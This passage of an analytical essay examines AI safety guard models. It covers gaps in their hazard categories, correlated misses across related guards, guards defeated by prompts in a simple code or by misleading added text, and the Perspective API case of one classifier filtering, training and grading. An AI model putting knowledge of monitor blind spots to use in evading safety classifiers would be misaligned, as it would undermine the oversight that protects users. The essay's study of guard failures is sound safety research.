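Writing a good category is still hard. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* that labelling replies one at a time works poorly for psychological harm, because an affectionate reply may be harmless once but damaging the hundredth time, depending on who reads it. They instead define eight behaviours that a classifier can recognise in a single reply, including claiming to have emotions, asking the user to stay because the AI needs them, and promising to always agree with the user.

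Their best detector found about 76% of the examples in a test with human labels, and about 86% of its flags were correct. Both figures are averages across the eight behaviours, and claims of emotion were much harder to detect than the rest. A deployer would still have to track flags over time, since a single flag proves little. People will also still disagree about some replies, since the clinicians OpenAI consulted agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable.

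### General guards on companion chats

Liao and colleagues also tested whether existing guards detect harmful replies from AI companions. Their test has 528 harmful items and 329 safe ones. Its 13 categories include familiar ones, such as hate speech, and four about the relationship between user and companion: disregard, control, manipulation and infidelity.

Liao and colleagues ran each guard once with its own policy and once with the companion categories. The third guard, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, is policy-adaptive, meaning it applies rules the deployer supplies at the time of use. The researchers also trained a version of Llama Guard 3 on 16,846 examples of companion conversations and called it CompanionGuard. The counts below follow from the accuracy and F1 scores they report.

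| Guard | Harmful items caught, own policy | Harmful items caught, companion policy | Wrongful blocks, own policy | Wrongful blocks, companion policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 120 | 82 | 30 | 11 |
| Qwen3Guard | 249 | 160 | 110 | 45 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 190 | 244 | 71 | 62 |
| CompanionGuard | – | 390 | – | 89 |

Llama Guard 3 caught fewer harmful items after Liao and colleagues gave it a list that named the harms. Its F1 was zero on all four relationship categories, meaning it never correctly assigned an item to any of them. Qwen3Guard also scored zero, which is less surprising because it normally works with a fixed policy. Even gpt-oss-safeguard scored zero on disregard and manipulation.

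Adding a missing category to a guard's instructions may therefore do little if the guard has never learned to recognize it. Training on new labels did much more. CompanionGuard, which was trained this way, had an F1 of 78 on control and 76 on infidelity, though only 24 on disregard. It has the same underlying model as Llama Guard 3, so much of the original failure must have come from the training rather than a lack of ability.

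But with this improvement, CompanionGuard also wrongly blocked 27% of the safe items, compared with 3% for Llama Guard 3 under the same policy. The safe items were difficult cases because many are harmful conversations cut off just before the first bad reply. Still, a companion app that blocked a quarter of its borderline replies would annoy many users.

CompanionGuard also had an advantage because its training conversations came from the same simulation as the test, and the same AI judge labeled both. On AICompanionBench, a set of real companion conversations, its F1 was 59, compared with 30 for Llama Guard 3. This suggests that the gain is real but smaller than the main test implies.

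Other subjects show similar gaps. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected more than 150 official policies from fields such as finance, law and education, used language models to write examples that violated them, and tested 19 guards. Llama Guard 4 caught 76% of the harmful cybersecurity items but only 3% of those based on the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety and the smaller version of ShieldGemma caught none of the finance items.

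Llama Guard 4 has a privacy category, so some of those misses may be ordinary classification errors. But a privacy category like AILuminate's covers the exposure of sensitive personal details, and a company can break the GDPR without exposing any, for instance by using customer data for a purpose customers never agreed to.

Not every guard had these gaps. IBM's Granite Guardian 3B caught 88% of the GDPR items, and even Llama Guard 2 caught 60%. One family of guards can therefore catch harms that another popular family misses, which is an argument for testing with more than one.

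### A test of cultural coverage in Hindi

A hazard category can have a broad definition even when all the examples under it come from one culture. MLCommons commissioned a study of this problem from Tattle, an Indian organisation that works on online harms. Tattle's *AI Safety Benchmark Datasets in Hindi* (2024) describes how 24 experts, including journalists, social workers and psychologists, helped produce 2,000 Hindi test prompts on hate and sex-related crimes. The experts met in six online workshops in September and October 2024.

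MLCommons gave Tattle a sample of another supplier's Hindi prompts for comparison. Tattle concluded that the hate prompts were translations from American English. Several concerned prejudice against Black or Jewish people, who are not the main targets of hate in India, and the language was too formal. Ghosh and colleagues confirm that MLCommons let its main suppliers combine machine translation with human revision.

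Tattle's own hate prompts had different targets. Of roughly 1,000, 228 concerned religion, 131 caste and 64 tribal communities. Tattle's prompts on sex-related crimes covered acid attacks and the abortion of female fetuses, among other subjects. The other supplier's prompts on sex-related crimes were more relevant than its hate prompts, but left out many settings and relationships that matter in India.

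AILuminate's definition of hate covers attacks on people for their "sensitive, personal characteristics", which could easily include caste. MLCommons could fix that gap with better examples, without changing the category. The experts also found problems in the rules themselves. Version 0.5 of the benchmark treated facts about a crime as safe, but Indian law forbids identifying the victim of a sex-related crime. Many people have searched online for victims' names in notorious cases, and a chatbot that supplied one could break the law even if its answer was factual.

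Some experts had also seen chatbots respond to questions about self-harm or domestic violence with resources in other countries. Such an answer passes the test even though someone in India can't use the helpline it gives.

Tattle did not run its prompts through guard models, so the study doesn't measure how many more harmful messages guards miss in Hindi. The experts also had no time to review one another's prompts. The project does show that translated tests can leave out the main forms of a harm in another country, even when the category has the right name. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026), which examines how Tattle made the dataset, says that showing this was one of Tattle's aims.

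### Whether a common list is easier to repair

Defenders of common standards can reply that every list omits something, and the MIT AI Risk Repository supports this point. In December 2025 its editors added nine more frameworks, which contributed about 200 new risk categories and brought the total to more than 1,700. Some of these probably describe similar risks at different levels of detail, but no list that a rater could use would include them all.

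A common public list also makes omissions easier to find. Anyone can read AILuminate's 12 definitions and notice that none mentions delusions, whereas outsiders can't inspect a company's private policy. MLCommons published its own list of limits and paid for a study that criticised its prompts. It later admitted in *The Performance and Representation Gap* (2026) that generic risk frameworks miss harms that depend on local context. The paper describes more than 7,000 prompts with images that partners in four places have written and checked.

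In one of the prompts, a user asks whether a clock would make a good retirement gift for a Chinese colleague. The gift might cause offence because the Chinese phrase for giving a clock sounds like one about attending to the dying. Each team decides what counts as an appropriate answer in its own culture. MLCommons supplies the common framework and says it is adapting its 12 categories for each region as well as translating them.

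Guard developers can also share repairs. Once somebody has labelled several thousand companion conversations, every developer could train on them, which would take much less work than each company finding and labelling the problem separately. A common definition would make the labels easier to reuse.

The weakness of this defence is that a shared list changes slowly. OpenAI controls its own tests and added two categories within months of the press reports, but MLCommons needs a large group to agree. Almost 18 months after those reports, its list still has 12 categories, and none is for delusions or emotional dependence. The list also still omits bias, which Ghosh and colleagues named as a gap in early 2025.

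Having many lists does not guarantee a quick response either. PKU-SafeRLHF already had a category for psychological harm, but that did not lead the makers of the most popular guards to add one. For delusions, the warnings that got a response came from users, their families and journalists, who did not need a list to recognise that something had gone wrong.

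## What guard models have in common and whether they miss the same cases

Besides missing harms that their categories leave out, guards may also miss the same messages that their policies forbid. If the monoculture argument is right, they do, because deployers depend on the same guards or closely related ones (premise 2) and sharing makes guards fail on the same inputs (premise 3).

### Base models, data and labels

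Two guards can share a base model, labelled data, a policy or any combination of these. The table draws on descriptions in *TRACE* and by Stepanov and Smechov.

| Guard | Developer | Starting point | Labelled data | Hazard categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (original) | Meta | Llama 2 | HH-RLHF and in-house | Six of Meta's own |
| Llama Guard 2 and 3 | Meta | Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.2 | HH-RLHF and in-house | Adapted from MLCommons |
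| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | Llama 4 | In-house | Adapted from MLCommons |
| Aegis | NVIDIA | Llama Guard | Aegis dataset | 13 of NVIDIA's own |
| Nemotron guard | NVIDIA | Llama 3.1 | Nemotron dataset | NVIDIA's, or the deployer's |
| ShieldGemma | Google | Gemma 2 | HH-RLHF and in-house | Four of Google's own |
| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI | Mistral | WildGuardMix | 13 in its data |
| PolyGuard | Carnegie Mellon and the Allen Institute | Qwen2.5 | PolyGuardMix, which builds on WildGuardMix | Its own, or the deployer's |
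| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | Qwen3 | In-house | Nine of Alibaba's own |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | gpt-oss | In-house | The deployer's |

Of the 18 guards that *TRACE* tested, 14 started from two families of base model, six from Meta's Llama and eight from Alibaba's Qwen. Researchers chose which guards to test, so this mix may differ from what companies run. IBM's Granite Guardian, which *TRACE* did not test, belongs to IBM's own Granite family.

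The training data overlaps in less obvious ways. Meta and Google both used HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations from Anthropic, so Llama Guard and ShieldGemma were trained partly on the same source despite having different base models. WildGuardMix has been reused more widely, and according to Stepanov and Smechov, it went into PolyGuard, ServiceNow's AprielGuard and their own Opir. Opir is unusual because it is a small model that scores all the labels at once instead of writing out a verdict. A deployer who chose it for variety would get a different kind of classifier, but one trained on some of the same examples as WildGuard. Developers who reuse the labels along with the examples also inherit any labelling mistakes.

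Aegis is the most direct example of one guard model being built from another, because NVIDIA fine-tuned it from Llama Guard. For its later Nemotron guards, NVIDIA started from a general Llama model instead.

Qwen3Guard relies heavily on a single model family. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes how several Qwen models voted on the labels for much of the training data. A Qwen model also wrote unsafe answers for the guard to learn from, and another later corrected labels. The votes matched human labels well, with an F1 above 0.9 on a sample. But if Qwen models consistently misjudge some kind of message, the guard would learn their errors from the training data. YuFeng-XGuard, also from Alibaba, is built on Qwen3 too.

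So the open guards are closely related, though their policies vary a good deal. This supports the weaker half of premise 2, that deployers choosing among open guards are often choosing among related models.

### How much deployers use each guard

It's much easier to find out where a guard is available than who uses it. Microsoft, Cloudflare and NVIDIA all offer versions of Llama Guard, but a catalogue entry doesn't show how many customers chose it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* calls Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard "widely adopted" without giving a figure. The comparisons in *TRACE* and by Kang and colleagues also don't report what share of chat products run each guard.

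The hiring debate had somewhat better evidence. Bommasani and colleagues cited a single supplier of screening software, HireVue, with 700 corporate customers, including more than 30% of the Fortune 100. For language models, they cited 24 million downloads of Google's BERT in one month of 2022. Download counts are a poor substitute for customer counts, because a student's experiment and a chatbot with a million users may each count once, while an automated system may download the same file every day. A company that has copied an open guard can also run it for years without the developer knowing.

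Open guards are also only part of the market. According to *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026), the social network Bluesky uses a commercial supplier, Hive, to automate six of its nine main moderation labels, and human moderators assign the other three. Bluesky filters people's posts, not a chatbot's answers, but chat companies can also buy filtering from OpenAI, Microsoft or Amazon. If most of them do, the monoculture to worry about could be a paid service that outsiders can't inspect.

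Any count would also have to separate versions, because two companies that both say they use Llama Guard may have quite different filters. On the harmful items that Kang and colleagues based on the GDPR, Llama Guard 2 caught 60%, Llama Guard 3 caught 25%, and Llama Guard 4 caught 3%.

The stronger half of premise 2, that deployers have converged on the same guard, may be true, but it is unproven because the guards' market shares are unknown.

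### The component-sharing hypothesis

The component-sharing hypothesis, which Bommasani's group tested on automated decisions, is that when decision-makers share training data or models, more individuals will fail with every one of them. Like Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio, the group's measure divides the observed rate of joint failure by the rate that independence predicts, but it covers any number of systems:

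H = P(all k systems fail) / (p1 · p2 · … · pk)

Here p1 to pk are the failure rates of the k systems. H rises steeply with the number of systems, so an H for two guards isn't comparable with an H for three. Two identical guards that each miss 10% of harmful messages have an H of 10, while three have an H of 100.

To test the effect of shared data, Bommasani and colleagues trained models for different tasks. With German credit records, for example, one model predicted whether a loan was good and another whether its amount exceeded 2,000. The models were trained either on the same people or on separate groups drawn from the same source. Across three datasets and four types of model, training on the same people generally raised H while leaving error rates almost unchanged.

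There were exceptions, and the gap shrank as the training sets grew. Even the models with separate groups learned from one source with one set of labelling rules. Guards with entirely separate data differ more, so the experiment may understate how much sharing a dataset matters.

In a test on photographs of celebrities, pairs of classifiers built on the same base model failed together less often than pairs trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers expected. One classifier in each pair looked for earrings and the other for necklaces, and the shared base model was CLIP, a large image model. The researchers suggest that the models trained from scratch picked up the same quirks of the celebrity photographs because they had seen nothing else, while CLIP had learned from far more varied images.

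The pattern for text came closer to the hypothesis. Models built on RoBERTa, a language model, had the most similar outcomes when the researchers left RoBERTa unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top. Retraining the whole model reduced the similarity. But so did a method that left 99.92% of RoBERTa's original parameters in place, and by about the same amount. The proportion of a model that two systems share is evidently a poor guide to how alike their failures will be. (The text datasets had no individuals in common, so these comparisons concern failure rates for men and women, not single messages.)

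Guard developers usually retrain the base model on a large labelled set. If the results for text carry over to guards, this retraining should weaken the influence of a shared base, and shared labelled data should be the greater worry. The results may not carry over, because Bommasani's models performed different tasks, such as spotting earrings and necklaces, whereas all guards perform roughly the same task.

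### What separate miss rates reveal about overlap

Direct comparisons of guards show large disagreements and some complete overlaps. But most of these comparisons publish a miss rate for each guard without reporting how many items two guards both missed.

Two guards' separate miss rates still limit the share of harmful items that both can miss. If one guard misses a share a of the harmful items and another misses a share b, the share that both miss is at least a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of a and b.

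The test by Kang and colleagues includes finance items on matters such as fraud, insider trading and money laundering. The smaller version of Granite Guardian missed 14% of the harmful finance items, and WildGuard missed 23%. The share that both missed could be anywhere from zero to 14%, and would be about 3% if their misses were independent. The published rates therefore don't show whether these two good guards have the same weaknesses or opposite ones.

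The limits are much tighter for guards that do badly. Azure Content Safety, the smaller ShieldGemma and the older of two OpenAI moderation services all missed every harmful finance item. H would be exactly 1 here, because three guards with miss rates of 100% would all miss everything even if their errors were independent. A deployer who looked only at H would see no sign of a problem.

The overlap probably comes from categories missing from their policies, rather than from a shared inability to recognise forbidden messages. ShieldGemma checks for sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment, but not insider trading.

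Other guards caught most of the same finance items, but catch rates alone make some of them look more accurate than they are. Kang's group made a safe counterpart for each harmful item, so we can use each guard's recall and F1 scores to estimate how many safe items it blocked.

| Guard | Harmful finance items caught | Safe finance items wrongly blocked (implied) |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B | 86% | 4% |
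| Llama Guard 2 | 83% | 74% |
| WildGuard | 77% | 1% |
| Aegis Defensive | 61% | 1% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 61% | 47% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 49% | 49% |
| Llama Guard (original) | 14% | 1% or less |

Llama Guard 3 flagged safe and harmful finance items at the same rate, so it was no better than chance at telling them apart. Llama Guard 2 caught many of the harmful items, but mainly because it flagged nearly everything. Running either model alongside WildGuard would catch some of the items WildGuard misses, but only because the added model's flags were close to random. Granite Guardian is a useful alternative to ShieldGemma in finance because it caught most of the harmful items and rarely blocked safe ones.

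### Guards and the models they came from

If a common origin makes guard models fail together, a guard built from another should miss many of the cases the original missed. Aegis is a good test of this because it was built from Llama Guard.

Training on new labelled data changed Llama Guard a great deal. The original missed 86.5% of the harmful finance items, while Aegis Defensive, the stricter of two retrained versions, missed 39.1%. Even if Llama Guard also missed every item that Aegis missed, Aegis must have caught at least 55% of Llama Guard's misses. The implied wrongful-block rates are both around 1% or lower, so Aegis didn't achieve this by flagging more of everything.

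These figures don't rule out a common weakness. Aegis may have missed only items that Llama Guard had also missed, in which case NVIDIA's training corrected many of the inherited misses but not all. The published rates are also consistent with Aegis having made new mistakes.

Majumdar and colleagues compared Llama Guard 4 with Llama 4 Scout, the general model it came from. They collected 4,000 Bluesky posts and judged by hand which ones broke the platform's rules. In a set of 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already moderated, the researchers agreed that about 840 were harmful. When given Bluesky's policy, Llama Guard 4 missed 39% of those and Llama 4 Scout missed 4%. So Llama 4 Scout must have caught at least about 90% of the harmful posts that Llama Guard 4 missed.

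Scout flagged 2% of the harmless posts from reputable organisations and the guard flagged more than twice as many, so Scout wasn't simply stricter. The guard has only 12 billion parameters, far fewer than Scout, which may explain some of the gap. But most of the guard's misses evidently didn't come from Scout, so they must have arisen when Meta turned the general model into a guard.

The evidence from guards that share a base model is weaker but similar. Llama Guard 3 8B and NVIDIA's Nemotron guard are both built on Llama 3.1. In *TRACE*, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 73 on prompts and 66 on answers, while the Nemotron guard had 86 and 81. With such different scores, the two guards can't have made all the same mistakes, but they may still have made many in common.

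*TRACE* itself attributes more to the base model, because guards built on Qwen generally did better than guards of similar size built on Llama, Mistral or Gemma. Part of that lead may come from the test's links to Qwen. The harmful prompts came from S-Eval, which researchers at Alibaba, Qwen's developer, helped create and which also supplied the training data for Octopus, one of the Qwen-based guards. Three language models decided which items were harmful, and one of them was a Qwen model, so a mistake it shared with a Qwen-based guard could count as a correct answer.

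### Different rules, different verdicts

Two guards can disagree about a message without either failing if one guard's policy forbids it and the other's doesn't. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* shows how much these policy differences matter by testing guards on two public sets of prompts, a strictly labeled one from NVIDIA's Aegis project and a more permissively labeled one from OpenAI.

| Guard | F1 on Aegis prompts | F1 on OpenAI prompts |
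|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 89.4 | 72.1 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 70.3 | 82.1 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 91.4 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose mode | 76.0 | 81.3 |

WildGuard scores 19 points higher than ShieldGemma on one set and 10 points lower on the other. The ranking of Qwen3Guard's two modes also reverses between the sets, even though both modes use the same classifier and differ only in how they treat its middle label, "controversial". Much of the apparent difference between WildGuard and ShieldGemma could therefore be a difference in strictness.

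Alibaba created that middle label by comparing guards that shared almost everything. When the developers doubled the proportion of safe examples in the training data, the guard began to label some borderline messages safe that it had previously labelled unsafe. They then trained pairs of models on the same half of the data, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe ones, and ran both on the other half. They labelled a message "controversial" if the two models gave conflicting verdicts. So guards with the same base model and the same pool of examples still disagree near the boundary of the policy. This method does not show whether the two models missed the same clear-cut cases.

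The inconsistency was greater for prompts than for answers. According to the Qwen Team, this is because some datasets label borderline questions as safe, on the assumption that the chatbot will answer sensibly, while others label them as unsafe. The results of a study of shared misses that used only prompts would therefore reflect a lot of disagreement about policy.

Guards can also appear to agree because of their policies. Alibaba's private Chinese test of politically sensitive topics has 1,412 prompts, 862 of them harmful. Qwen3Guard 8B in strict mode had an F1 of 88.6 on this test, compared with 19.8 for Llama Guard 3, 17.8 for WildGuard, 13.0 for ShieldGemma and 5.7 for a Nemotron guard, all from other developers. If these four guards' flags were right at least as often as random flags would be, the guards caught about 12%, 10%, 7% and 3% of the harmful prompts, so at least two-thirds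 of those prompts got past all four.

The four guards weren't designed to enforce Alibaba's rules, since most other developers have no category for politically sensitive topics. Counting these prompts as shared misses would therefore mostly measure how Alibaba's policy differs from other developers' policies, rather than correlated failure.

Test settings can also distort comparisons. In Kang's finance test, the larger ShieldGemma caught only 1% of harmful items. In *TRACE*, the same model wrongly blocked safe items much more often than it missed harmful ones. The two tests used different material, but such a large difference suggests that instructions or thresholds differed as well. A guard that seems to complement another in one test may not do so in the deployer's own product.

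### One policy for every model

Guard models are harder to compare when they follow different policies. Majumdar and colleagues gave every model Bluesky's policy, but the results for Llama Guard 4 suggest that sharing a policy only partly solves the problem.

The guard missed 47% of the harmful posts that Bluesky had already moderated when it used its own categories. Switching to Bluesky's categories and detailed rules lowered this to 39%, only about a sixth fewer misses. The guard kept missing insults, nudity and graphic images even though the instructions defined them. Liao and colleagues had similarly found that, with companion chatbots, naming the missing harms in Llama Guard 3's instructions did not help it recognise them.

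This matters for premise 3 because it separates two explanations. If the guard had missed the posts only because its own list didn't forbid them, Bluesky's rules should have fixed most of the problem. Since they didn't, most of the misses must come from what the guard had learned. Any other deployer who pastes a custom policy into Llama Guard 4 is likely to meet the same resistance, so customised products may be more alike than their policies suggest. (Meta designed the guard for conversations with chatbots, and it may adapt better to a policy for those.)

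Shieldstral, a policy-adaptive guard from the French company Mistral, made a different kind of error: it flagged many harmless posts. It missed just 3% of the harmful posts in the moderated set, so it must also have caught about nine in ten of Llama Guard 4's misses there. But in a random sample of posts from the platform, fewer than 3% were harmful, and Shieldstral flagged 34%, while Llama Guard 4 flagged 7%. Most of Shieldstral's value as a second opinion would depend on flagging about a third of ordinary posts.

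The study also measured agreement between models, but only for general-purpose models that can read text and images. Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 agreed strongly on the moderated posts, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They agreed even more on the other sets. Adding detailed rules to the instructions usually increased agreement between models.

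The two models caught 97% and 96% of the harmful posts in that set, so they agreed mostly because both were right. Their high agreement therefore isn't evidence that they miss the same posts. Many of the disagreements were about which label to apply, such as whether a picture was pornographic or merely suggestive. Two of the researchers reviewed the disagreements and often couldn't agree on which model had decided better.

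A more relevant set contains 1,000 posts that resemble moderated ones but that Bluesky had not moderated. The researchers judged 35% of them harmful. Of those harmful posts, Gemma 4 missed 12%, Google's Gemini 3.5 missed 13%, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 missed 14% and Qwen3.5 missed 16%. These similar rates do not show whether all four models missed the same difficult posts, because models of similar quality would have similar rates even if they missed entirely different posts.

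### Inputs that defeat unrelated guards

Some of the overlap in what guards miss has nothing to do with shared parts or policies. *TRACE* includes harmful prompts disguised in a simple code. PolyGuard, which had the best overall score on prompts, fell from an F1 of 91 to below 5 on this group. The original Llama Guard, WildGuard and Octopus scored zero, so they missed every one of these prompts.

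These guards come from three organisations and started from Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Their failures coincided because the input was hard for this kind of classifier, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory would predict. A deployer couldn't have avoided the misses by switching among the three. Llama Guard 3 8B did better, with an F1 of 55, though it scored well below WildGuard and Octopus on prompts overall. So a guard that is weaker on average can be the better choice against a particular trick.

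In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) examined seven layered safeguards and could not show that any pair was more diverse than their baseline.

An experiment by Kang and colleagues points the other way, because guards differed widely in how well they handled text designed to mislead them. The experiment added such text to items that five leading guards had all caught. WildGuard then missed an average of 20% and the larger Granite Guardian 93%. If both faced the same altered items, WildGuard caught and Granite Guardian missed nearly three-quarters of them.

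### The comparison that is still missing

None of these tests reports which items each guard missed, so we can't tell whether related guards share more misses than unrelated ones. The results for Aegis and Llama Guard 4 suggest that a strong effect from the base model is unlikely. Shared labelled data is still a plausible cause of shared misses, but none of these studies isolated its effect.

The 18 guards in *TRACE* happen to include suitable pairs.

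| Pair | Base model | Labelled data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B and the Nemotron guard | Same (Llama 3.1) | Different datasets |
| WildGuard and PolyGuard 8B | Different | PolyGuard's builds on WildGuard's |
| ShieldGemma 9B and Qwen3Guard 8B | Different | No overlap listed |

With thresholds matched, researchers could count the harmful items that each pair of guards misses together. If the Llama pair had clearly more joint misses than ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard, after allowing for differences in their miss rates, the base model would be the likely cause. The same result for WildGuard and PolyGuard would suggest that the data was the cause. The verdicts needed for a first attempt already exist, because calculating the published scores required running every guard on every item. Kang's set has more than 100,000 items in eight domains, which should be enough to check whether two guards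 that miss different items in cybersecurity miss the same ones in finance.

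## One classifier as filter, training signal and judge

A developer can use the same classifier to clean the training data, reward the model for safe answers, guard the finished product and score the safety test. Whatever the classifier misses then goes unnoticed at every stage. Even a complete list of which products run which guard wouldn't show this dependence, which can exist within a single company.

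### A measured rate of zero

Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 answers, and 50 of them (5%) are harmful. Its guard, a classifier, detects 80% of harmful answers, so it blocks 40 and lets 10 through. The true rate after filtering is 1%. The company then tests the product using the same classifier, at the same threshold, as the judge. The classifier labelled those 10 answers safe as the guard, so it labels them safe again as the judge, and the company reports a rate of 0%.

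| Judge | Harmful answers that passed the guard | Found by the judge | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guard itself | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Another classifier that shares half the guard's misses | 10 | 5 | 0.5% |
| Another classifier with independent misses (also 20%) | 10 | 8 | 0.8% |
| People who recognise every harmful answer | 10 | 10 | 1% |

The 0% does not show how safe the product is. If the guard recognised only a fifth of harmful answers, 40 would get through and the measured rate would still be 0%. The evaluation also misses wrongful blocks, because the judge labels the blocked answers harmful, just as the guard did.

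Using the classifier in training as well makes the model safer but may not prevent these ten answers. Suppose training removes 30 of the 40 harmful answers that the classifier detects and none of the ten that it doesn't. The model now writes 20 harmful answers instead of 50. The guard blocks ten of them, and the same ten as before reach users. The classifier now detects only half of this model's harmful answers, although it would still detect four-fifths of those in an ordinary test set.

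### How Perspective became the usual measure

The best-documented case of this circle involves Perspective API, an older kind of classifier launched in 2017 by Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse. The free service gave a piece of text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Moderators at the *New York Times* and Reddit used the scores to find comments worth reviewing. At its peak the service handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026).

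Language-model researchers adopted Perspective after Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) used it to build a test in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took 100,000 English sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, and cut each in half. A language model continues each first half 25 times, and Perspective scores the continuations. The main results are the highest score for each prompt, averaged across prompts, and the share of prompts that produce at least one toxic continuation.

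Perspective therefore helped select the prompts, scored the continuations and supplied training labels. When Gehman and colleagues trained the language model GPT-2 further on text that Perspective rated non-toxic, the share of harmless prompts that led to a toxic continuation fell from 48% to 23%, again according to Perspective. They also checked Perspective's scores against their own judgement, and the two agreed on 88% of a sample of web documents but only 80% of a sample of GPT-2's writing, which was the kind of text the test would mostly contain.

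In 2023 Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman called this "the standard evaluation technique" for toxicity in language models. Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), which draws on an interview with her, reports that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used Perspective to evaluate outputs and reduce harmful training data. *GLaM* (2021), for example, tests a large Google model with Gehman's prompts and Perspective's scores.

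Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 to filter training data. The team attributes its spread partly to its price, its speed and Google's reputation, and partly to its use in earlier studies, because anyone who wanted to compare their results with those studies needed to use it too.

### What human raters noticed

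In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) removed training documents with high Perspective scores but used a separate classifier to filter the model's output, so that Perspective would not both filter and grade the same answers. With the strictest filtering at both stages, the share of harmless prompts that led to a toxic continuation fell from 44% to 1%.

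Human raters agreed that the filtered models were less toxic, but most of the continuations that Perspective still scored above 0.75 were false alarms. Of the continuations scoring above 0.5 from the model with the most heavily filtered training data, 30% contained the word "gay". A developer who lowered the score further might have removed little except harmless mentions of gay people.

The raters also disagreed with Perspective about dialect. When the prompts were tweets in African-American English, 22% led that model to write something Perspective called toxic, compared with 14% for tweets in white-aligned English. People found similar levels of toxicity in both. The filtered models had also become worse at predicting text, and the loss was largest for text by or about marginalised groups. (The study is weaker evidence about toxic text that Perspective missed, because Welbl and colleagues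 deliberately showed raters more of the high-scoring continuations.)

Other researchers found similar biases. Perspective once rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. Jigsaw published this failure and then ran a public competition to address it. Perspective also gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English a score of 0.97. Jigsaw announced a much improved model in 2022, but *Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023) tested the updated service and still found "troubling shortcomings" in several categories.

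Hartmann and colleagues argue that using Perspective both to filter training data and to score models hid such biases. If a classifier wrongly flags a dialect, filtering removes that dialect from the training data, and the resulting model rarely writes it. The same classifier then gives the model a better score because the dialect is missing. The mechanism is persuasive, but their account rests on a literature review, and they did not measure how much it changed any particular model.

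### Retraining, new rankings and closure

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time but did not offer numbered versions that users could select. It had a mailing list for announcements but warned that it could not notify users of every update. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) tested how these updates affected published results by running old text through the service again.

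When the RealToxicityPrompts sentences were rescored in February 2023, the number of prompts rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, though the prompts had not changed. The number of sentences in the top quarter of the toxicity scale fell from 25,000 to 5,228.

In April, rescoring the answers of 37 language models in HELM, a widely used collection of benchmarks, changed the scores of 13 models on its main toxicity measure and the ranks of 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd, though its answers were the same. Although HELM had been running for only about six months, its models had not all been scored with the same version of the test.

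Newer versions generally gave lower scores, which distorted comparisons between methods for reducing toxicity. A new method could look better than it was if a researcher scored it but copied an older method's result from an earlier paper. For one method, the average of the highest scores fell from 33.2% to 23.6% within months of publication, and Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that explained the drop. They advised researchers to record the date of every score and to rescore old text before using it in comparisons.

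That advice will soon be impossible to follow. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day and offers no direct help with migration. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, with the date of each request because no version number was available. The archive preserves the old measurements, but nobody will be able to score a new model's answers on the same scale.

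### Which problems came from sharing

It would be easy to treat the whole episode as a case of monoculture. Much of it had other causes.

| Problem | Main cause | Would open, numbered versions have prevented it? | Would different classifiers have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings that changed with no new answers | Unannounced retraining | Yes, if each comparison used one version | No, each could have changed too |
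| Results that nobody can rerun | One private owner | Yes, if someone kept copies | No, but each closure would affect fewer results |
| The same bias in training data and grades | One tool in both roles | No | Yes, if the filter and the judge had different biases |
| The same bias in many laboratories' work | Sharing | No | Only if the alternatives lacked it |

Sharing a classifier makes outsiders less likely to notice when a developer uses the same one to filter a model's outputs and to judge them. If rival companies, academics and the people who run the benchmarks all grade with that classifier, none of them gets a result that contradicts the developer's. A laboratory could create the same circularity alone with a private classifier. Sharing also need not make rankings unstable, since many laboratories could use an open classifier with numbered versions without their rankings changing unexpectedly.

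A wider variety of classifiers would have helped only to a limited extent. Academic classifiers also flagged African-American English too often. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions and so uses Jigsaw's concept of toxicity.

Sharing also helped expose Perspective's faults, which are unusually well known because so many people used it and Jigsaw published more about it than most companies do about their products. Hartmann and colleagues concede that closed competitors may be no better, since nobody can inspect them. OpenAI's free moderation service, an obvious replacement, has a fixed list of 13 categories and a name that always points to the latest model, so researchers who switch to it could face the version problem again.

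### Guard models as training rewards

Developers now use guard models much as researchers used Perspective. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a prompt, a reward system scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A guard model can supply these scores.

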